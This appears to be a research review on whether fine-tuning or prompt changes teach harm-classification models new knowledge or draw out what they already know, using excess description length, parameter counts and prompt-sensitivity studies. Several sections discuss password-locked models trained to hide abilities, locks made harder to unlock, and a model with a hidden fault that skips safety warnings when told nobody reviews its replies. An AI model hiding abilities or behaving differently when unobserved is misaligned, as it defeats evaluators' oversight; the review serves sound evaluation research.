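Suppose a platform fine-tunes a model on 100 labelled posts, and its accuracy at spotting harassment rises from 50% to 90%. The labels may have taught the model what harassment is, or the model may have known already and needed only a few examples to start using what it knew. The accuracy figures don't show which happened, since a model with no idea of harassment and a model that fails to use what it knows can both score 50% before fine-tuning. A probe may show that the model already had the information, but not that the training drew on it.

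*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition in which a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask a model to translate like a professional but can't give it a French–English dictionary. Content policies fall between these two cases. The policy "Threats are violations" relies on what the model already knows about threats, while a policy that explains 200 coded slurs is closer to the dictionary. The definition also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may still find a prompt that works. Other researchers have therefore tried to measure how much a model has to learn before it performs well.

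### Counting the information in the labels

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose excess description length (EDL), a measure of how much a model learns from its training labels that also helps it with new examples. EDL starts from the ordinary training loss. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, its loss on that label is −ln p, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that can only guess between "harmful" and "harmless" gives each a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.82, the loss is 0.20 nats.

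EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum runs over all n training posts, where xᵢ is the i-th post and yᵢ is its label. θᵢ₋₁ is the model's weights after training on the first i − 1 posts, and ℓ is the loss on yᵢ with those weights. Each label therefore counts once, before the model could have memorised it from training.

The second term uses the final weights, θ*, which may come from many more passes through the same data. L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out posts from the same source. Some loss usually remains even after good training, because reviewers disagree or a post is ambiguous. Multiplying L_test by n estimates the final model's total loss on n labels, and subtracting this from the first term leaves the extra loss from having started with a worse model.

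Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who have identical copies of the starting model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the posts, but only Alice has the labels. She sends the labels one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for labels to which the model assigns higher probability. After each label, Alice and Bob update their copies in the same way. The total length of her messages is the sum in the formula, and by the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. If she then used the trained model to send the labels of n new posts, the message length would be about n · L_test. EDL is the difference between the two lengths.

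Random labels provide a check on EDL. If a coin flip determines whether each post is labelled "harmful", a model that assigns each label a probability of one half has a total loss of 69 nats on 100 training labels and the same loss on 100 new ones, so the EDL is zero. Memorising the training set in later passes cannot raise the EDL, but it can make it negative if the model becomes overconfident and its test loss rises. On average, EDL is at least zero as long as training does not make the model worse on new data.

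### An example with 100 harm labels

Two hypothetical models both start at a loss of 0.69 and end at 0.20 after 100 labels. The quick model's loss stays at 0.69 for the first five labels and then drops straight to 0.20. The gradual model's loss falls evenly over all 100 labels, averaging 0.445.

- Quick model: 5 × 0.69 + 95 × 0.20 − 100 × 0.20 = 2.45 nats, or about 3.5 bits.
- Gradual model: 100 × 0.445 − 100 × 0.20 = 24.5 nats, or about 35 bits.

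A before-and-after comparison would show no difference between these models, but the gradual one absorbed ten times as much information from the labels. The quick pattern suggests elicitation, because 3.5 bits seem too few to describe harassment to a model that knew nothing about it, but are enough to pick one of about eleven definitions the model could already apply.

A low EDL is not enough to establish elicitation, however. The table shows what happens if the developer stops training earlier.

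| Training labels | Quick model: EDL in nats | Quick model: EDL per label | Gradual model: EDL in nats | Gradual model: EDL per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.049 | 6.1 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 24.5 | 0.245 |

After ten labels, the gradual model has the lower EDL because it has learned so little. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how EDL changes as the training set grows, and compare it with the improvement in performance. In elicitation, EDL per example keeps falling, while in teaching it may rise at first. This can happen when a task has many parts. If a policy covers 20 equally common kinds of violation, a developer needs about 72 random violations, on average, to include each kind at least once. Until then, new examples keep introducing kinds that were missing from the training set.

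Real losses are much noisier than these. If the loss on individual posts has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the sum over 100 posts has a standard deviation of about 5 nats. A researcher could then distinguish the gradual model from the quick one with a single training run, but would have to average over many random training sets to show that the quick model's 2.5 nats were above zero.

EDL also depends on the training procedure. If the learning rate (the size of each update) is too low, a model may need 100 examples to learn what it could have learned from five. A rate that is too high can reduce accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and a tenfold increase in one model's learning rate cut its accuracy from about 86% to 68%. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same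 procedure for every model in a comparison. But a rate that suits one model may be wrong for another, so repeating the comparison at several rates would be safer.

Rare harms have little effect on EDL. Suppose threats to staff make up 1% of posts, and training lowers the loss on those posts by 1 nat. This lowers the average loss by only 0.01 nats. The developer might conclude that the labels taught the model almost nothing, even though they had taught it to recognise the harm the platform cared about most. Calculating EDL separately for each category would reveal this, given enough examples of each.

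### When a model only learns how to answer

Loss may fall sharply early in training only because the model is learning the answer format. Suppose a developer asks for a 1 or a 0, but the model puts 90% of its probability on other words, such as "Yes" or "This". The correct label then gets a tenth of the probability it otherwise would, which adds 2.3 nats (ln 10) to the loss on every post. If five examples are enough to correct this, they add 11.5 nats to the EDL, whether or not the model can tell harmful posts from harmless ones. As the training set grows, EDL per label falls, as it does in elicitation.

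A model may also learn the format first and the task later. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall while the model learns the format and possibly rise while it learns the task. If an experiment stopped after 20 labels, a researcher might see only the fall and mistake teaching for elicitation.

They suggest counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or putting all answers into a standard form. For harm labels, a score based only on P(1) and P(0) does this, but the model can still learn how common each label is. If 90% of posts are harmless, a model that ignores the posts and always gives "harmful" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.33, less than half the loss from always giving it 0.5. A few labels may be enough to teach the model this. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts solves the problem.

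An experiment by Alderete and colleagues shows how misleading the loss can be. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to write "safe" or "unsafe", and in one version they added the same sentence after every label. The model learned the sentence within a few hundred training steps, after which the sentence contributed almost nothing to the loss. A loss computed over every token would therefore have shown a large, rapid improvement unrelated to safety. The model's accuracy was 78.2% with the added sentence and 78.7% without it.

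Other results suggest that format alone does not explain the improvement. Martin and Roger trained models with one classification prompt and tested them with a paraphrase, and the improvement was unchanged. It also remained when the answers were switched from 1 and 0 to "yes" and "no". If the models had learned only to produce particular tokens, that switch should have removed the improvement.

Another of Martin and Roger's results is harder to interpret. Training a model to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative made it better at spotting records in which an AI system was secretly working on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Film reviews can hardly have taught it to do this. They attribute part of the gain to the model's extremely poor calibration on the task before training, meaning that its probabilities were a bad guide to how often it was right. The training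 may therefore have improved how the model expressed its judgement more than the judgement itself.

### How few bits or parameters are enough?

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The most persuasive is one in which the researchers controlled whether the model already had relevant knowledge. They first taught it a skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information it needed to learn a related task. The advance teaching cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the learning curve from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. The researchers also found that EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels at random.

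*Bits That Count* (2026) adds reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and complex reasoning to the tasks studied. When a model already had an ability, a few bits of information from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues limited the number of parameters that training could change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny share of a model with billions. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, about two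 or three lines of text. Most of what the model needed for those tasks must already have been in its other weights.

The argument is weaker for yes-or-no labels. If a model ranks posts well by harmfulness but labels nearly all of them harmless, shifting its threshold could close most of the gap in accuracy, and changing one well-placed parameter might be enough to shift it. This would still count as elicitation, since the model could already rank the posts, but a researcher would need AUC to distinguish the shift from a better understanding of harm.

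Donoway and colleagues also report that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning above a certain amount of information per trained parameter, about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Harm labels are unlikely to reach either threshold with an adapter of ordinary size. Alderete and colleagues, for example, trained about 8.1 million LoRA parameters on 29,095 labels, which is 0.004 bits per parameter at one bit per label. To use these thresholds as a test, a researcher would need a far smaller adapter than anyone would use in practice.

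*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the length of the shortest program that brings a model up to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of new weights, so all of these methods can be compared on one scale. No one can calculate the true minimum, but any program that reaches the score puts an upper limit on it. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model OLMo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school maths problems. Without such help, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%.

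A short program is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed, but a long one is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. EDL has the same limitation, since a slow learning curve may reflect a poor training procedure rather than missing knowledge.

The starting model also matters. The base version of OLMo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while the fully trained version gained little from more than about 10,000. The later training included some of the same maths data, which may explain some of the difference. For harm labels, a few examples might therefore elicit knowledge from an aligned model that its developer had to teach to the base model.

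A comparison model can help show what a given amount of training does when the knowledge is missing. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. In each pair, only one model had a hidden fault, such as failing to warn users of danger when its instructions said nobody would review its replies. None of ten techniques for provoking the fault, including planting the first words of a reply, distinguished the models. The researchers then trained both models on 450 open examples of the fault, changing only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden fault came to show it more strongly.

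The difference between the two models disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained too few parameters, because neither model learned the fault, and it shrank when they trained too many, because both did. So no fixed number of parameters separates elicitation from teaching. They also did not establish how often their method gives a wrong answer. They tested behaviour, not classification, but their use of a matched comparison model would still carry over to harm labels.

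### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers can also hide a model's ability and see what it takes to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with *password-locked models*, training a strong model to give its own good answers when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers by fine-tuning without the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

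For coding, maths and explaining errors in code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the model, Mistral 7B, needed a few hundred examples to recover most of its performance. The researchers suggest this is because a whole written answer contains more information than one letter and is harder to memorise.

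This makes it harder to use learning speed to detect latent knowledge of harm. A choice among four answers provides at most two bits on average, and a harm label provides at most one. Suppose a locked harm classifier stayed at a loss of 0.69 for 300 labels before dropping to 0.20. Its EDL would be 147 nats, or about 212 bits. That is six times the gradual model's EDL in the earlier example, even though the locked classifier already had the knowledge. Needing hundreds of labels is therefore weak evidence of teaching, and a threshold that works for long written answers may fail for classification.

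Transfer between subjects may be a better sign that training has elicited knowledge rather than taught it. Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked a model on several subject areas, then trained it on examples from only one. Performance usually recovered in the other areas too, even when each had its own password, although the multiple-choice results varied by subject. Examples from one subject could not have taught the model the facts of another. However, training on an area that had not been locked was not very effective, so a lack of transfer does not rule out latent knowledge.

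The quality of the examples also limits what fine-tuning can recover. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained well below their performance with the password. More examples did not close this gap. Platforms' labels also contain mistakes, so a classifier fine-tuned on them may not use everything the model knows.

Knowledge may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that fail for ordinary reasons, because the lock can be a simple switch that depends on the password and the locked model has already been trained on the task. In a small experiment with models of 18 million parameters, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later by fine-tuning. A model that has never used its knowledge of harassment to label posts may need even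 more data.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and steering the model's internal activations. The researchers tested these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind, made harder to unlock with a training method called circuit-breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible.

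Multiple-choice questions are the closest of these tasks to labelling harm, since the model picks from a short list of answers in both tasks. Prompting succeeded on these questions, which suggests that developers should try several good prompts before collecting labels. If the prompts fail, developers should try fine-tuning before concluding that the model lacks the knowledge.

### What a test on harm labels would look like

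Little of this evidence comes from safety classification. Donoway et al., *Bits That Count* and Vergara-Browne et al. used tasks such as maths, reading and translation. The studies of hidden abilities used exam questions, maths and code. Kane et al. looked for unwanted behaviour in a model's own replies. Both Alderete et al. and Martin and Roger trained models on harm labels, but they judged the results by accuracy and AUC. No one seems to have published a measurement of EDL on harm labels.

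The experiments by Alderete and colleagues show why existing results leave it unclear whether training elicits knowledge or teaches it. Their models with 400 million parameters scored 48% and 51.5% before training, where chance is 50%, and 78% to 85% after training on 29,095 examples. The first saved version had already trained on 4,000 examples, so a drop in loss after the first five examples would have gone unnoticed. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 77% to 79% from a prompt alone, which is good evidence that it already had much of the relevant knowledge. The small models may have had some too, but they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. This suggests that they learned at least partly from peculiarities of the training set.

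A direct test could use mostly existing methods:

1. Choose a policy and put it in the prompt. Collect equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts, and score only the probabilities of 1 and 0.
2. Teach the answer format first, using an unrelated question such as whether a post mentions a place.
3. Train on sets of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 harm labels. Record the loss on each label before the model learns from it, and repeat with many random samples and several learning rates.
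4. Run the same training on a model that has the knowledge but hides it. A researcher could make one by password-locking a good harm classifier.
5. Run it again on a task the model cannot know, such as posts in which newly invented code words decide the label.
6. Shuffle the labels and check that EDL falls to about zero.

The locked classifier would produce a curve for elicitation and the invented code words would produce one for teaching, both from examples that provide only a yes or a no. If the curve for real harm labels resembled the locked classifier's, the researcher would have much better grounds for calling the improvement elicitation than a low EDL alone could provide.

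Repeating the experiment without the policy in the prompt would help separate general knowledge of harm from the platform's own decisions. The model may recognise the angry parcel customer's vague threat but still need to learn whether the platform forbids it. If test loss were the same with and without the policy, the difference in EDL would estimate how much of the information in the labels the written policy could replace.

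## Which changes to a prompt improve classification, and how stable are the gains?

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to draw out what a model knows about harm. A developer can add a definition, some labelled posts or a request for step-by-step reasoning in a few minutes. But a higher score may only mean that the model formats its answers better or flags posts more readily. Small differences in wording can also change the results as much as the change the developer meant to test.

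### Naming the task and the answers

A prompt may fail because it doesn't make clear what kind of answer the developer wants. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts, which contain no instructions, with prompts that name the task and the permitted labels. They used ten versions of each and tested three Llama models on film reviews, news stories and exam questions.

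With minimal prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct sentiment of a film review in 4% of its written answers, because it often continued the text without stating a label. With instructions, it was right 73% of the time. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two labels instead of reading the answers, with accuracy at 69% for minimal prompts and 85% for instructions. But by the same measure, the base Llama 3.2 3B was less accurate with instructions (78%) than with minimal prompts (83%), and the standard deviation across the ten prompt wordings rose from 5 points to 12.

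The researchers also trained probes on the models' activations and found that the kind of prompt made little difference until the last layers. The activations mostly encoded the answer with either kind of prompt, and the better prompt helped the models output it. This is elicitation in a strict sense, although the tasks did not include moderation.

The score P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) can look reasonable even when the prompt is bad. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.0002 and "0" a probability of 0.0001, the score is 0.67, even though nearly all the probability is on other words. Pecher and colleagues found that the logits of the label words correlated with accuracy, with a correlation as high as 0.76 in one case. A developer should therefore check that the two labels together get most of the probability before trusting the score.

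### Definitions and their order

A definition can show the model what a platform counts as harmful. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025) measured the effect of adding a definition by changing a prompt step by step. They tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model now several generations old, on 500 texts from each of four languages. The Bengali, German and Hindi texts were machine-translated into English. The table gives the weighted F1 as a percentage.

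| Prompt | Bengali | English | German | Hindi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.9 | 38.3 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Definition of hate speech | 34.6 | 34.0 | 39.2 | 36.4 | 36.0 |
| Definitions of both classes | 39.6 | 52.6 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| Both definitions, order reversed | 43.7 | 51.3 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| 4 labelled examples, no definitions | 33.1 | 33.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
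| 16 labelled examples, no definitions | 38.4 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Guideline with explained examples | 59.1 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 73.7 |

Defining hate speech added only 1 point on average, which is within the noise for samples of this size. Adding a definition of what is not hate speech gained about 7 more points, and reversing the order of the definitions gained another 3. Defining what is not hate speech may have helped because the model strongly favoured the label "hate speech", and the added definition made it more likely to use the other label.

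These gains start from a very low base. On a balanced dataset, a classifier that gives every text the same label has an F1 of 67% for one class and 0% for the other, for a weighted F1 of about 33%. The bare question scored barely higher, partly because the model often declined to answer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to use both labels. Prome and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on hate speech data with LoRA before they tested the prompts, so the results don't show the effect of prompting alone.

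*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested increasingly detailed definitions of hate speech in zero-shot prompts on three datasets. More detail helped some models but not others, and some models missed less hate speech when given it. It helped most when the definition covered the exact distinction that a test case depended on. Even a precise definition may have no effect if the model still classifies content by its existing concept of harm.

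The order of the definitions may affect the model's threshold for calling content harmful more than its ability to tell harmful content from safe content. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested models that read a policy and judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. When the researchers put the conditions for "safe" before those for "unsafe", the verdicts of three of the four main judges shifted towards "safe". This rewrite could also change which verdict the policy favoured in borderline cases, so order may not be the only cause. Prome and colleagues report no AUC, so their 3-point gain could be a similar threshold shift.

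### Labelled examples

A few labelled posts in a prompt can show a model the answer format, how often each label occurs and where the boundary between labels lies. Published results conflict on how much these examples help.

The clearest gain came from adding examples to the prompt in a student project, *From BERT to Owen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025). Four hateful and four harmless examples raised the F1 of Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, by 0.15 to 0.20, averaged over five random seeds. *Case as Judge* (2026) also found large gains from a fixed set of examples. For hate, precision rose from 50.9% to 65.4% and recall from 55.8% to 64.7%, and both measures rose in the other four categories too. A rise in both is better evidence than a higher F1 alone, because moving a threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other. Fine-tuning did much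 better still, with 80.6% precision and 84.8% recall for hate.

By contrast, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that none of the few-shot prompts tried for hate speech matched the zero-shot prompt. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) added two examples to the prompts of six models of varying ability. The average change was almost exactly zero when the models had to find every violation in a post from a fixed list of categories. When the rules varied with the setting, such as a shopping site or an esports chat, the examples raised F1 by 0.030 on average, and by 0.073 under the rules for a coding forum.

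Four examples did not improve Llama 2's performance and sixteen added about 4.5 points, perhaps partly because of which examples were chosen. The four-example prompt that Prome and colleagues print labels a sentence calling a man a pervert as "not hate speech". Their much more successful guideline prompt labels a nearly identical sentence as hate speech and explains why. The guideline prompt changed several things at once, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement, but examples that contradict the intended rule are unlikely to help.

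These studies suggest that examples help most when a model does badly without them or when the rule is unfamiliar. A capable model that already recognises insults has little to gain from seeing two more examples. However, the studies used different models and datasets, and Llama 2 gained little from examples even though it did badly without them.

Examples can also be chosen separately for each post. Mazzoni and Failla searched a labelled collection for the five posts most similar to the one being classified and added them to the input, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026). They tested Jev and Laya, two recent models that read ordinary language but return a probability or a choice instead of writing text. The table shows their results with and without the retrieved examples.

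| Model | Dataset | F1 (%) | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | OLID (tweets) | 62.3 → 64.6 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 0.789 → 0.816 |
| Jev | HateXplain (social media) | 64.5 → 66.3 | 56.3 → 63.3 | 0.749 → 0.755 |
| Jev | ModerationBench (Bluesky) | 71.8 → 79.6 | 84.4 → 87.4 | 0.902 → 0.940 |
| Laya | OLID | 62.0 → 56.1 | 74.5 → 52.9 | 0.800 → 0.702 |
| Laya | HateXplain | 57.3 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 43.3 | 0.604 → 0.515 |
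| Laya | ModerationBench | 46.7 → 53.8 | 62.2 → 50.5 | 0.658 → 0.723 |

Jev ranked posts better with the examples on all three datasets. Laya's result on HateXplain shows that F1 can mislead, since its F1 rose by 2 points while its AUC fell almost to the level of guessing. Its accuracy of 43.3% and F1 of 59.3% imply that it correctly passed harmless posts in only about 2% of all cases, so it was flagging nearly everything.

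Retrieved examples may also supply the answer instead of drawing out the model's existing knowledge. On a test with 41 hate speech policies, adding similar labelled sentences to the full list of policies raised the share of exactly correct decisions by Jev from 29.4% to 51.6%. Mazzoni and Failla then removed the written policies and replaced the policy names in the examples with arbitrary codes. Jev still got 52.5% right, though it also had fewer policies to choose from. Because the codes had no meaning of their own, much of its success must have come from the labels on similar sentences. The search drew on more than 3,000 labelled sentences, many more than "few-shot" usually means.

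### Reasoning before the label

Some posts express hate only by implication. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, gives the example "He's one of those people", whose hostility is clear only once the reader works out which group the writer means and what the phrase implies. The survey concludes that writing out these inferences before the label significantly improves performance on subtle cases.

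*SoftHateBench* (2026) tested this idea on veiled hate with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. When given the missing steps between a post's surface claims and its hostile conclusion, all three models detected more of the hate, with the largest gains on the most heavily veiled posts. The paper concludes that the models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the argument behind it. However, the added steps supply part of the reasoning that the models would otherwise have to do themselves. A fairer test would also add equally suggestive steps to harmless posts and check whether the models started flagging them.

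Letting a model produce its own reasoning has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues tested two models with their "thinking" mode on and off. When the models had to find every violation in a post, reasoning lowered macro-F1 from 0.57 to 0.47 for DeepSeek-v3.1 and from 0.58 to 0.52 for GLM-4.5. When the rules changed, reasoning raised DeepSeek's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM's from 0.57 to 0.55. It also increased DeepSeek's time per answer from 10 seconds to about 70.

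The researchers suggest that open-ended reasoning can lead a model away from the literal instructions. The labels may also have favoured the answers DeepSeek gave without reasoning, because DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of the three models that labelled the dataset. Human experts decided a label only when all three models disagreed. GLM-4.5 didn't help label the dataset and still did worse with reasoning, so biased labels can't be the whole explanation.

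Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning helped larger models judge which conversations were harmful, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that the hidden state already contained most of the useful information before reasoning began. Reasoning may be worth the extra time when a post implies something without stating it or a rule has several conditions, and unnecessary when the model can recognise the violation directly. A checklist of narrower questions can also make a model consider each condition.

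### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

*Automatic prompt optimisation* replaces a developer's trial and error with a search. *promptolution* (2025), a software library for such searches, describes a loop that scores a prompt on labelled development data and then changes it, for example with the help of another language model. A typical version has five steps:

1. Run the current prompt on labelled posts and collect the mistakes.
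2. Give another model some of these mistakes and ask what went wrong.
3. Have that model propose several rewrites of the prompt.
4. Score every rewrite on the development posts, keep the best and return to step 1.
5. When the search ends, test the final prompt on posts that played no part in it.

If the classifier keeps flagging angry customers, for instance, the second model might suggest adding "Do not flag complaints that mention no physical harm" to the prompt. The search may also revise parts of a prompt separately. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) includes a hate speech task whose prompt has separate sections for background knowledge, hints, reasoning and the answer.

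The fifth step matters because the search picks the prompt with the highest score, and some of that score is luck. Suppose a developer tests 30 rewrites on 100 posts each, and all have a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 88% on average, an apparent gain of 8 points even though no rewrite is better than the original. Testing all the prompts on the same posts makes their errors more alike, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. The effect is larger with smaller samples, because the standard error rises to more than 6 points with 40 posts.

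The search can also overfit more visibly, by turning the mistakes it finds into examples in the prompt. In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) tried to limit this with a tool for people who want to filter their own social media. Each prompt has a general description, lists of what to catch and what to leave alone, and four examples. The tool proposes changes to the rule most closely related to a mistake instead of rewriting the whole prompt. The user then chooses among the best-scoring changes.

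In an experiment with 16 people, these prompts performed about as well as those from a leading fully automatic method, and all the participants preferred the new tool for revising their filters. Restricting the edits therefore didn't seem to reduce accuracy much, though a modest difference would be hard to detect with so few people. The study compared two kinds of optimisation, so it doesn't establish how much either adds to a carefully written prompt, and there is still little evidence on this for moderation.

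### How much wording alone can change

The main objection to all these results is that a prompt's effect may depend on its exact words. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether six chat models had given harmful answers to 400 requests from HarmBench. Zhang wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm. They varied in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim in the answer or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge the role of an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

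Depending on the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or role moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. Across the six models, the range averaged 13.4 points over all prompts and 10.8 points from rewording alone. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average rate only from 10.7% to 13.6%, so a developer who tested one wording of each could easily have found the opposite.

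Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate for these requests varied by 39.6 points across wordings, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. That alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points, while the average over the six models varied by about 12. The overall variation therefore probably reflects unclear rules on copyright more than anything about violence or cybercrime. The judge labeled none of the harassment answers harmful under any wording, so the lack of variation there is not evidence that harassment labels are stable.

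Without human labels, Zhang could not determine which wording was most accurate. One set of wordings generally gave higher rates under every combination of structure and role, so it could have lowered the judge's threshold while leaving its ranking of the answers nearly the same. Zhang also ran each prompt only once on each answer, so some of the changed verdicts may have been random.

### Separating wording from random disagreement

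A model may give different labels to the same post even when the prompt is identical. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, designed a test that takes this into account. Each judge receives the same item four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. One pair of wordings asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate", with a yes or no answer in both cases. The effect of the wording is then

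agreement between A and B − agreement between repeats of the same wording

If a judge gives the same answer 98% of the time when the same prompt is repeated but 92% of the time when the prompt is reworded, the effect of rewording is −0.06. If both figures are 92%, rewording had no measurable effect.

A judge that often disagrees with itself on repeat runs can look more stable on this measure than it is. Suppose it flags a post with probability p under wording A and q under wording B. Two runs with A agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a run with A agrees with a run with B with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average repeat agreement for A and B from the agreement between wordings gives −(p − q)². With p = 0.7 and q = 0.3, this is −0.16, although the wording changed the chance of a flag by 40 percentage points. A judge that always flagged the post under A and never under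 B would score −1. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

Researchers tested 25 judges on 880 items. On yes-or-no questions about facts, rewording reduced agreement by 0.057 on average. The largest drop, 0.181, came when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and it shrank to 0.074 when the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low". A binary harm label should therefore be more stable than a score on a five-point scale, although none of the tasks involved harm.

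Weng and colleagues made the same correction for safety policies. They rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved its scope, exceptions, strictness and other features. The table shows how often the verdicts changed when the researchers reran an identical prompt, and how many more changed after a rewrite.

| Judge | Changed on an identical rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front |
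|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Without the correction, most of GPT-5.4-mini's random changes would have looked like sensitivity to wording. Counting format failures as changes would also raise Gemini's figure from 7.6% to 26.6%, because it often returned verdicts that the researchers' software could not read.

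In the researchers' figures, judges react much more strongly to real changes in policy than to rewrites that keep its meaning, although the researchers describe the two reactions as about equal. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. The most disruptive equivalent rewrite, a change in sentence structure, changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts beyond the noise. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no changes beyond the noise. Stronger models may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but one model and a short policy are not enough to establish that. An error rate of several percent would still matter to a platform, and it is larger than many of the gains studies report for a better prompt.

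### Testing whether a gain is real

Suppose a developer adds a definition of acceptable complaints to the parcel company's prompt and F1 rises by 3 points. A test of that gain would take five steps:

1. Set aside a group of labelled posts before writing any prompts. Use other posts for examples, prompt searches and choosing a threshold.
2. Write at least five wordings of the old prompt and five of the new one, and have someone check that the wordings within each group mean the same thing. Compare the group averages, and check whether the difference is large relative to the spread within each group.
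3. Run every prompt at least twice on the same posts, with the settings and software that the platform will use. Count unreadable answers and refusals separately from wrong labels.
4. Compare AUC. If the platform can tolerate only a few false alarms, set a threshold for each prompt that gives the same false-positive rate on the development posts, then compare recall on the posts set aside.
5. Count the posts on which the old and new prompts disagree, and check which prompt was right.

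The posts on which the old and new prompts disagree can be used to estimate how much a measured gain might vary by chance. If the prompts disagree on 40 of 400 posts, and the new one is right on 25 of those and the old one on 15, the new prompt classifies 10 more posts correctly, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. The standard error is about √40 / 400, or 1.6 points, so the true change could plausibly be between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 5.6. At the same rate of disagreement, the developer would need about 600 posts for a 2.5-point gain to be significant at the usual 5% level.

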